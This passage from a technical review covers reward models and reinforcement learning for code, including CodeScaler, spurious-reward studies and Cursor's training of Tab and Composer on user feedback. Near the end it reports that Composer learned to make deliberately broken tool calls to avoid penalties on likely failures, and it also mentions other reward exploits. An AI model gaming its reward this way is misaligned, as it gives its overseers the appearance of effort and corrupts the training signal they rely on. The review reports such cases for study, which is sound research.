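The chat part is small, so a gain of 2.4 points would mean little by itself. But chat and mathematics improved at all three model sizes, and mathematics improved more than code each time, so some benefit probably did carry over.

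Much of the gain may have come from style having less influence on the scores. The largest gains were on hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer. Both programs in a CodeScaler training pair came from the same policy and were ranked only by test results, so formatting was probably a poor guide to the label. Style may not explain everything, because the 8B model also gained 2.4 points on normal pairs, where the styles match. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves judgment in general. To establish that, they would need to give Skywork's model the same amount of extra training on another subject.

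Results on the Themis benchmark were less favourable. CodeScaler-8B scored 79.1% overall, slightly below the 80.0% of the Skywork model it started from. Its correctness score was almost unchanged, but its score for speed fell by 3.4 points and its scores for readability and security by just under 2 each. The 4B and 1.7B versions also scored lower overall than their starting models. Training on contest programs seems to have made the models slightly worse at scoring qualities that the tests did not measure.

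CodeScaler's code training used Python, and Zhu and colleagues tested it on four other languages by having it choose the best of eight programs. It matched or slightly beat Skywork's model in each language, with its largest lead, 1.9 points, in Java.

### Step-by-step scores from mathematics to code

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether process reward models trained on mathematics could help select programs.

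After reading the problem and the steps so far, the model gives a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. Training minimises the average over all steps of

$$-\big[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. If a step is wrong, giving it a probability of 0.1 costs 0.11, while giving it 0.9 costs 2.30. A solution that goes wrong early can therefore get a low score at that point even if the later steps look reasonable.

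Labelling every step by hand would be expensive, so a language model can instead complete the solution several times from a given step. If almost none of the completions reach the right answer, that step or an earlier one is probably wrong, and a binary search can find where the error began. Chen and colleagues used several language models and kept only the steps where all the models agreed on where the error was.

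Two process reward models, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B, were trained, one on mathematics and the other on programming solutions. Each chose among eight programs per problem, or four when QwQ wrote the programs. The table averages the results on four programming benchmarks.

| Model writing the programs | One attempt | Majority vote | Chosen by mathematics model | Chosen by code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
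| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

Selecting programs with the mathematics model raised the share of correct programs by 4 to 6 points over a single attempt. That model did better than the code model in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and the same in two. Most of the differences were small, which suggests that the two models were about equally useful.

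This result does not show that mathematics is generally as good a source of training data as code. The mathematics data had gone through the agreement filter, while language models had both written and labelled the programming solutions, so cleaner labels could have made up for the change of subject. Both reward models also started from a 72B model that already had substantial programming knowledge, and the study does not measure how well that model would have chosen without the extra training.

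Chen and colleagues found that the mathematics model tended to give higher scores to solutions in which the writer stopped to reconsider an approach. Reconsidering is often useful in both subjects, but a policy could also learn to write "let me check" without checking anything. In the Themis results, AceMath, which scores whole answers, did fairly well on correctness but little better than guessing on memory and security.

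### Two ways to get a score from a language model

After direct preference optimisation, the finished policy can itself serve as a reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this implicit kind of reward model with the usual explicit kind:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

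Here $h$ is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and $u$ is the explicit model's scoring layer. An implicit model scores an answer by the change in its probability during training. An answer that has become twice as likely gets a higher score than one that has become half as likely.

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs with the same loss, starting from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One set of runs used 2,000 chat pairs and the other used 1,000 mathematics pairs. The table shows average accuracy, with the explicit model first in each cell.

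| Test | Trained on chat | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 / 64.6 | 48.7 / 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 / 57.9 | 46.7 / 43.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 / 83.0 | 60.4 / 74.0 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 / 73.7 | 98.8 / 51.5 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 / 59.3 | 97.1 / 97.2 |

Explicit reward models were better than implicit ones on chat, including on answers that GPT-4.1 had reworded, but implicit models were better on code regardless of the subject they were trained on. Training on mathematics did not help either kind on chat.

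The paper explains the chat results by looking at what a training step changes. If only the scoring layer changes, a step on a pair with answers $y_w$ and $y_l$ changes the explicit score of a new answer $\bar y$ to prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]$$

The new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the better answer's than to the worse one's. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the exact words matter less. For an implicit model, the change in score also depends on whether the answers contain the same tokens, so raising the score of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning.

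In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, using answers ending in "yes" or "sure" over answers ending in "no" or "never". They then tested the models on "certainly" and "absolutely" against "not really" and "nope". The explicit models got every pair right, while the implicit models got about 2% right.

The same sensitivity to words may help with code. RewardBench's code pairs come from a dataset in which people inserted bugs into correct programs, so the two versions can differ by only a few characters. But Razin and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they leave open why implicit models do better outside chat.

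The mathematics results should also be read with caution. An explicit model trained on 1,000 mathematics pairs got nearly all of the RewardBench mathematics pairs right, while the implicit model did worse on them after training on mathematics than after training on chat. If small models can become almost perfect with so little data, the better and worse answers probably differ in some way that is easier to spot than a mathematical error.

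Razin and colleagues also ruled out one common explanation for why implicit models are weak, that they must learn to produce good answers to judge them. They trained models to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never produced a valid route.

### Adapting to a new subject without labels

A developer may have plenty of prompts and answers in a new subject but no preferences between the answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a training method for this case, called DIAL. The reward model has two outputs. One is trained to score answers, using labelled pairs from the original subject. The other is trained to distinguish the model's internal representations of the two subjects, while the rest of the model is trained to make them indistinguishable.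 If this works, the scoring output can score answers in both subjects the same way.

| Transfer | Ordinary reward model | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| English answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Cleanly written posts to ordinary internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Short arguments to long essays (correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 |

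The first two tests used Reddit answers about law, science and general questions. They changed the language or the writing style but kept the subject. None of the four tests involved code or mathematics. In the essay test, a reward model trained with labels for the long essays reached a correlation of 0.855, so DIAL closed only a small part of the gap.

The method assumes that good answers in both subjects share something recognisable. Wu and Choudhury point out that the model can match the two sets of representations in the wrong way and still do well on the original subject. Moving from chat to code would be risky because the model might match polished chat answers with well-commented programs instead of correct ones.

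### Accuracy on pairs and usefulness in training

Two reward models with nearly the same pairwise accuracy can differ widely in how well they pick out correct solutions from a larger set. On the correctness pairs in Themis, Athene-RM-70B scored 87.7% and Skywork's 8B model scored 87.3%. Paul and colleagues then had both models score 40 model-written solutions to each of a set of contest problems, and measured how well each model's ten highest-scored solutions captured the correct ones. For Python, Athene scored 29.3% and Skywork 91.4%.

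Picking a correct program from a long list of candidates is hard. If only one of 40 programs is correct, and each wrong program has a 13% chance of scoring higher than it, then about five wrong programs will outscore it on average. Athene's much poorer result suggests that its accuracy also dropped when it had to judge programs written by models.

CodeScaler's training made it less vulnerable to tricks that fool automatic judges. On Python pairs altered with such tricks, it scored 75.4%, compared with 57.7% for the Skywork model it started from. The two models scored almost equally on the ordinary Themis correctness pairs.

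Zhu and colleagues directly measured how useful different rewards are in reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-8B-Base with each one. The last column shows the share of the trained policy's programs that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks. This average was 25.0% before training.

| Reward | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench overall | Choosing the best of eight | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
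| Skywork 8B | 73.6 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.9 | 72.2 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 73.1 | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 76.9 | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Unit tests | – | – | – | 37.0 |

Skywork's model scored nearly 7 points higher than AceCodeRM on RM-Bench code, but the policy trained with it was worse. CodeScaler-1.7B scored slightly lower than Skywork's 8B model on RM-Bench code and was worse at choosing the best of eight programs, but the policy trained with it scored 6 points higher.

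Part of CodeScaler's advantage came from safeguards around the reward model. Answers with several code blocks or invalid syntax got a reward of zero, and all other answers got a positive reward. Adding the same safeguards to Skywork's model raised the score of the policy trained with it from 29.3% to about 32.0%. Most of the remaining gap probably came from CodeScaler's training pairs. A policy of the same kind had generated them while training on the same problems, so they included many of the mistakes CodeScaler would need to detect.

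The policy trained with CodeScaler did slightly better than the one trained with unit tests, and with a 14B policy the lead grew to 4.2 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to more detailed scores. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, unit tests give each of them zero and the policy learns nothing, while a reward model can still score the most promising attempt higher. CodeScaler still needed unit tests, though, because its labels came from them.

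CodeScaler also kept some preference for longer programs. In one problem, the policy had to count the swaps needed to move all black balls to the right and white balls to the left. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a 661-character program that solved the problem in the wrong direction scored 7.53, a 97% preference for the wrong answer. Across training records, the wrong programs it ranked first were 28% longer than the correct ones it ranked first.

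A policy has little to learn from a reward model that gives almost the same score to every answer, even if the model ranks the answers correctly. On code, Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models ranked fewer pairs of answers correctly than their implicit ones did, but separated the two answers more widely relative to the overall spread of each model's scores (0.41 against 0.32). Razin and colleagues expect wider gaps to help reinforcement learning but did not train policies to check.

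Wu and Choudhury trained policies on a small set of requests that a model should either answer or refuse. After each round of training, they used DIAL to adapt the reward model to the policy's latest answers without new labels. The policy trained this way improved faster and did better on new requests than one trained with a fixed reward model.

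## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary prompts and rewards

Comparisons between RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually change both the prompts and the reward. An ordinary RLHF run uses chat prompts and a reward model, while a run with verifiable rewards uses mathematics or programming problems and an automatic check. If one policy then writes better code, the cause could be the prompts, the reward or both. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated their effects by training the same model many times and changing one at a time.

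### One recipe for every run

The main policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Every run used 5,000 prompts, went through them 15 times and used the same optimiser, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). There was no drift penalty. The prompts came from three sources:

- Mathematics: competition problems with reference answers.
- Mixed subjects: questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering, with some in business, economics and history.
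- Chat: open-ended requests from UltraFeedback, without reference answers.

For mathematics, a simple rule gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For mixed subjects, a small language model compared the answer with the reference, and a response with no identifiable final answer got −0.5. Other runs replaced these verifiers with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the whole response without using a reference answer. No run combined chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no answer to check.

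| Prompts and reward | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.5 | 44.1 | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 82.9 | 61.1 | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 84.2 | 62.2 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 81.1 | 57.6 | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.0 | 56.1 | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
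| Chat, reward model | 82.3 | 56.4 | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

HumanEval and MBPP test short Python functions. MATH500 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems, and AIME's are much harder. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the policy and an older GPT-4 model answer the same open-ended requests, and an AI judge compares their answers.

Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised HumanEval scores about as much as training on mathematics prompts with a verifier. The two runs' scores, 82.3% and 82.9%, differ by one problem out of 164. On AlpacaEval, the chat run scored 61.2% and the mathematics run scored 29.9%.

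On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised AlpacaEval by 4.4 points and lowered MBPP by 3.5, while the other scores in the table moved by less than 2. On mixed subjects, the same change raised AlpacaEval by 12.7 points but lowered HumanEval and MBPP by about 6 points each. With the reward model fixed, AlpacaEval rose from 34.3% on mathematics prompts to 47.8% on mixed subjects and 61.2% on chat, while HumanEval stayed between 78% and 82%. Good conversation seems to require both a reward model and open-ended prompts. Scores for writing short programs improved with every combination of prompts and rewards, by about 20 to 26 points on HumanEval and 12 to 18 on MBPP.

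The chat run's typical AlpacaEval answer was about 730 tokens long, compared with about 440 for the mathematics verifier run, but the chat run still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard when Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower AlpacaEval scores but kept the order, with 21.9% for the chat run and 8.9% for the mathematics run. The exact figure of 61.2% is less dependable, because the chat run had scored only 45.1% after ten passes through the prompts, and chat runs with two smaller Skywork reward models finished at about 54%.

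### Where verifiers keep an edge

On MBPP, the two runs with verifiers finished at 61–62% and the three with only a reward model at 56–58%. The chat run solved 19 fewer of the 399 problems than the mathematics verifier run. But the chat run reached 61.1% after ten passes before falling to 56.4%, and a chat run with a 4-billion-parameter reward model finished at 61.4%. So the deficit may come from training too long against one particular reward model.

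The mathematics verifier run's advantage on the hardest mathematics is also uncertain. It scored 14.3% on AIME, against 11.7% for the chat run. Yin and colleagues ran most configurations only once, but they trained one mixture twice, and its two AIME scores differed by 1.5 points. When they repeated four of the runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat run scored higher on AIME, at 15.7% against 13.5%. On MBPP, the 8B chat run again scored lower than the mathematics verifier run, but by only 2 points.

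### Mixing the rewards or using them in turn

A developer can use more than one source of reward. Yin and colleagues tried training on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts, and also trained with one reward after the other. When a run used both rewards at once, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale of 0 to 1.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
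|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, reward model for all | 81.1 | 56.6 | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed prompts, verifier for mathematics | 81.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 84.8 | 59.9 | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.5 | 57.4 | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then mixed subjects with verifier | 85.4 | 58.9 | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

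Using the verifier for the mathematics half added about 2 points on MATH500 and 3 on MBPP but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. Starting with the verifier and finishing with chat gave the best MATH500 score of any 4B run. But the sequential runs had twice as much training as the others, so the order may not be why they did well. It is also unclear which order is better for conversation, because one scored higher on AlpacaEval and the other on Arena-Hard.

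NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reasoning models first with RLHF, using a reward model, and then with verifiers for instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. The developers left mathematics and competitive programming prompts out of the RLHF stage because they trusted verifiers more than the reward model on those subjects. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts in that stage had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

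They also found that verifiers can reward bad responses. A check on the instruction "write a summary within 300 words" gives full marks to a terrible 200-word summary, and training on such checks alone reversed some of the improvement from RLHF.

### How much code the chat run contained

Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts with a reward model can generalise across subjects. This claim is about prompts, and even the chat prompts included technical ones. By their count, 24.0% (about 1,200) concerned technology and computing, though presumably not all of these asked for code, and 4.4% (about 220) concerned mathematics and statistics.

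Liu and colleagues of the Skywork project report that coding and debugging made up 32.7% of the data they collected for the reward model, and mathematics 7.5%. If those shares also hold for the 26 million pairs they kept, the reward model trained on about 8.5 million comparisons about code, nearly a thousand times as many as HelpSteer3's programmers supplied. For a small part of the data, human annotators had a language model run the code before judging it. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and language models wrote at least part of the text in more than 99% of the dataset.

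So the experiment can't show that judgments of everyday chat carry over to code. To test that, someone would have to remove the technical pairs from the reward model's training data and repeat the chat run.

The reward model's ability to tell good code from bad is probably not the main reason for the HumanEval gain either. The run with the mathematics verifier gained just as much, even though the verifier checked only final answers and the run's prompts included almost no programming.

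### New skills or better use of old ones

The likeliest explanation is that the base model could already write most of these functions, and training made it do so reliably in the form the test required. The starting scores support this:

| HumanEval | Before training | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.9 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
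| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.9 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

The 8B base model scored far below the 4B one, although its Python ability is very unlikely to be weaker. Part of the problem was formatting. In 239 of its 399 MBPP answers, it wrote line breaks or tabs as visible codes such as `\n`, so the programs would not run. Yin and colleagues converted these codes before scoring, which raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1%. The conversion made little difference on HumanEval, so other problems must have lowered the score there. The 4B base model often failed to stop, and 25.6% of its Arena-Hard answers reached the length limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training.

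HumanEval scores also changed too fast for the policy to have been learning to program. The 4B verifier run scored 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics prompts, far below the untrained model, and 81.1% after five passes. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. A chat run with 1,000 prompts scored slightly higher on HumanEval (83.5%) than the run with 5,000, but much lower on AlpacaEval (34.8% against 61.2%).

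Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, and its gain of 1.8 points on HumanEval is three problems. On MBPP, the verifier runs gained 3 to 5 points, while the chat run gained almost nothing. Chat training still raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 45.9%, so the small gains in code were not simply due to failed training. However, Llama differs from the Qwen models in more than its instruction tuning, so an instruction-tuned Qwen model would have made a cleaner comparison.

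The case for a real improvement is stronger in mathematics. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and format errors had been rare from the start. But the study doesn't break down errors this way for code. It also doesn't report how the base model does when the prompt includes a few worked examples, which would be easy to test. In an essay on reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat that baseline before anyone credits training with better reasoning.

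Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how misleading the starting scores can be. Many scoring programs look for the answer inside a box, a typesetting command that mathematics prompts often ask for. Under this kind of scoring, reinforcement learning on mathematics appeared to raise scores on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics by an average of 22.5 points in four pairs of 7B models. The gain shrank to 4.0 points when Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that also read answers in ordinary text, because the base models had already been giving many of the right answers outside the box. In a 32B pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from this difference in format. On mathematics questions, the base models already used the box, which fits the low rate of format errors that Yin and colleagues found.

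Given enough attempts, the base model could already do most of what the trained policies could. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 7.7% of AIME problems with a single attempt at each, and 33.3% at least once in 32 attempts. The chat run raised these scores to 11.7% and 36.7%, and the mathematics verifier run raised them to 14.3% and 38.9%. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model with 32 attempts solved more problems than either run (11 of 30, against 8 and 9), though differences this small mean little.

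### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly draws out existing ability, even a poor reward might work. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
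| Nothing: a coin toss decided | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama and OLMo models, however, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers usually had no effect or made the model worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's habit of reasoning by writing Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote Python and 35% when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with Python above 90%, even with useless rewards. Making the model open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by almost 22 points.

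It is less obvious how a coin toss can strengthen a habit. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Random rewards therefore push every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggest that the imbalance comes from a safety limit on each update. For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

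where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ is positive if the answer's reward was above average and negative if it was below. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a lucky reward stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. Upward pushes can therefore keep working on common tokens after they have stopped working on rare ones, and the model's existing habits grow stronger.

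This explanation is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit more from random rewards for other reasons. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests leaked test questions as an explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

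Leaked questions cannot fully explain why random rewards raise accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different stages of its original training. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. After a little further training on more carefully selected data, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, though half of the eight runs produced most of that gain. At some later stages, random rewards lowered accuracy on average. In the best runs on MBPP's Python problems, random and correct rewards began to help at the same stage of OLMo's training.

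A run with random rewards would be the most useful addition to the combinations of prompts and rewards that Yin and colleagues tested. If random rewards also raised Qwen3-4B-Base to about 80% on HumanEval, little of the gain could be attributed to the chat feedback or the mathematics verifier. Leaked questions could also have raised the coding scores, since HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. Leaks are less likely to explain the mathematics gains, because the trained policies also did better than the base model on single attempts at the 2026 AIME, which is newer than Qwen3.

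Rewards do affect some models that already write good code. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder started at 88.4% on HumanEval. Rewarding it for passing tests raised its score to 91.5%, while rewarding it for similarity to a reference solution lowered its score. For DiffuCoder, which does not write code strictly from left to right, a reward for valid syntax alone cut the score from 65.2% to 49.4%.

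### From short functions to whole repositories

Each problem in HumanEval and MBPP requires one short function. Professional programmers more often change a large existing project, where they have to find the right files and avoid breaking anything else. SWE-bench Verified tests this with real GitHub issues and checks the result by running the project's tests.

Nemotron-Cascade provides some evidence that RLHF can improve coding. Its three models had already been through extensive fine-tuning, so they could handle basic formats. RLHF raised their scores by 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and by 2 to 4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The developers credit shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which makes a model more likely to finish within its length limit. The training setup caused some of this change, since reasoning that ran past 12,000 tokens usually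 got a low score.

The same stage lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 12 to 21 points. The technical gains are ambiguous evidence of transfer from chat because the reward model had trained on HelpSteer3, including its code and STEM ratings, and the paper describes the RLHF prompts inconsistently. It describes them in one place as excluding mathematics and competitive programming, and in another as containing no code at all.

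Reinforcement learning on code repositories has relied mainly on tests for rewards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes DeepSWE, a software agent whose only reward was for verified completion of the task. Such a reward cannot distinguish between two failing patches, or between a clean patch and a messy one that both pass.

A reward model can fill these gaps, as CodeScaler did for contest problems that every attempt failed, but the results depend on how developers combine it with the tests. Suppose a patch earns 1 point for passing and up to 0.5 from a reward model. A passing patch always scores higher than a failing one, but the policy can also learn to write tidy patches that fix nothing. If the reward model's points count only when the tests pass, those patches earn nothing, but the policy again learns nothing from a bug that no attempt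 fixes. This safer rule suits tasks that the policy often solves, while harder tasks need some credit for partial progress.

*SWE-RM* (2025) reports the clearest gain from a reward model at this scale. Its reward model scores a software agent's work without running tests. Using it in reinforcement learning, instead of test results, raised the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points. The paper also warns, consistent with the CodeScaler results, that a reward model that is good at picking the best of several attempts may not be good for training.

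*SWE-World* (2026) replaces the test run with a language model that reads the patch and the tests, predicts a detailed test report, and then gives a reward of 1 or 0. This avoids setting up a working copy of every project, but the policy can exploit the model's mistakes about what the code would do. Both systems were built for software engineering, so neither shows whether a reward model trained mostly on chat would help with repositories.

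## Developers' choices in live coding tools

A company that runs a coding tool can train its models on how users respond to the models' output. Users accept a suggestion or keep typing, keep an agent's edit or undo it, and complain or move on to the next task. This implicit feedback costs little to collect and comes from real projects. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used it to train both its autocomplete model and its coding agent.

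### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. The next edit is often impossible to predict, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one solution, a separate filter that GitHub Copilot used in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%.

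Cursor made this decision part of the model's own training. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

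### Why the data must be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they earn a positive reward and less likely when they earn a negative one. The direction of each update is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $J$ is its average reward, $s$ is the state of the developer's code, and $a$ is the action, either a particular suggestion or silence.

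Suppose a model shows a suggestion half the time, and a single weight controls the log-odds of showing it. An acceptance raises the weight by 0.375 times the step size (0.75 × 0.5), and a rejection lowers it by 0.125 times the step size. Three rejections therefore cancel one acceptance, which again gives a threshold of 25% acceptance. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

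The formula averages over actions chosen by the current model. After an update, the existing data shows how developers reacted to the previous model. If the new model suggests whole functions where the old one completed single lines, the old data contains no reactions to whole functions. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update, in a round that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

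The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. Having fewer unwanted suggestions helps developers concentrate, but the model could have achieved this mainly by learning when not to make a suggestion, so the result is not evidence that the accepted code got better.

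### What happens after acceptance

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study of completions in JetBrains editors, warns that developers often accept a suggestion and put off checking it. Acceptance therefore does not show that a developer has checked the code. Developers in the study accepted about 30% of the suggestions they saw.

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), Liang, Bairathi and colleagues tracked 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of these completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or completely gone. The researchers left out completions whose later edits they couldn't trace. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may differ for current tools.

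Abandonment on this scale could change which suggestions a model should learn to show. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.05, so it is worth showing. If developers abandon 31% of what they accept, the chance that they keep it is only about 21%. Giving the 0.75 reward only for code still present after 15 minutes would lower the expected reward to −0.04, so the model should not show the suggestion.

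Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier ones. A model could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making more suggestions to people who accept readily, without writing better code.

A developer's later edits to a suggestion reveal more about what was wrong with it. In Liang and colleagues' data, 56% of the saved edits changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality and 10% adapted details such as names and values. Small models trained on these edits became better at predicting the developer's final version. On 15 test problems, they made fewer unnecessary changes than leading models, but the best small model scored 0.53 for correctness, compared with 0.71 for the best leading model.

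### Training an agent on user reactions

In 2026, Cursor used similar training for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. An agent can read files, run commands and edit several parts of a project before the user responds. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

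Cursor starts each training round with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model. It converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions on a set of coding tests, and releases it. The process takes about five hours. Each update needs a lot of data because the rewards are noisy.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users:

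| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Cursor took these measurements itself and published them without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't say how long an edit has to last to count as persisting. The improvements are probably small in absolute terms. If one message in ten had been a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative decrease of 3.13% would mean about three fewer per thousand messages. Some of the decrease could also come from faster responses, since people may be less dissatisfied when they wait less.

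Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left examples with broken tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Suppose it succeeds at a task one time in five, earning 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training discourages real attempts but not broken calls. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

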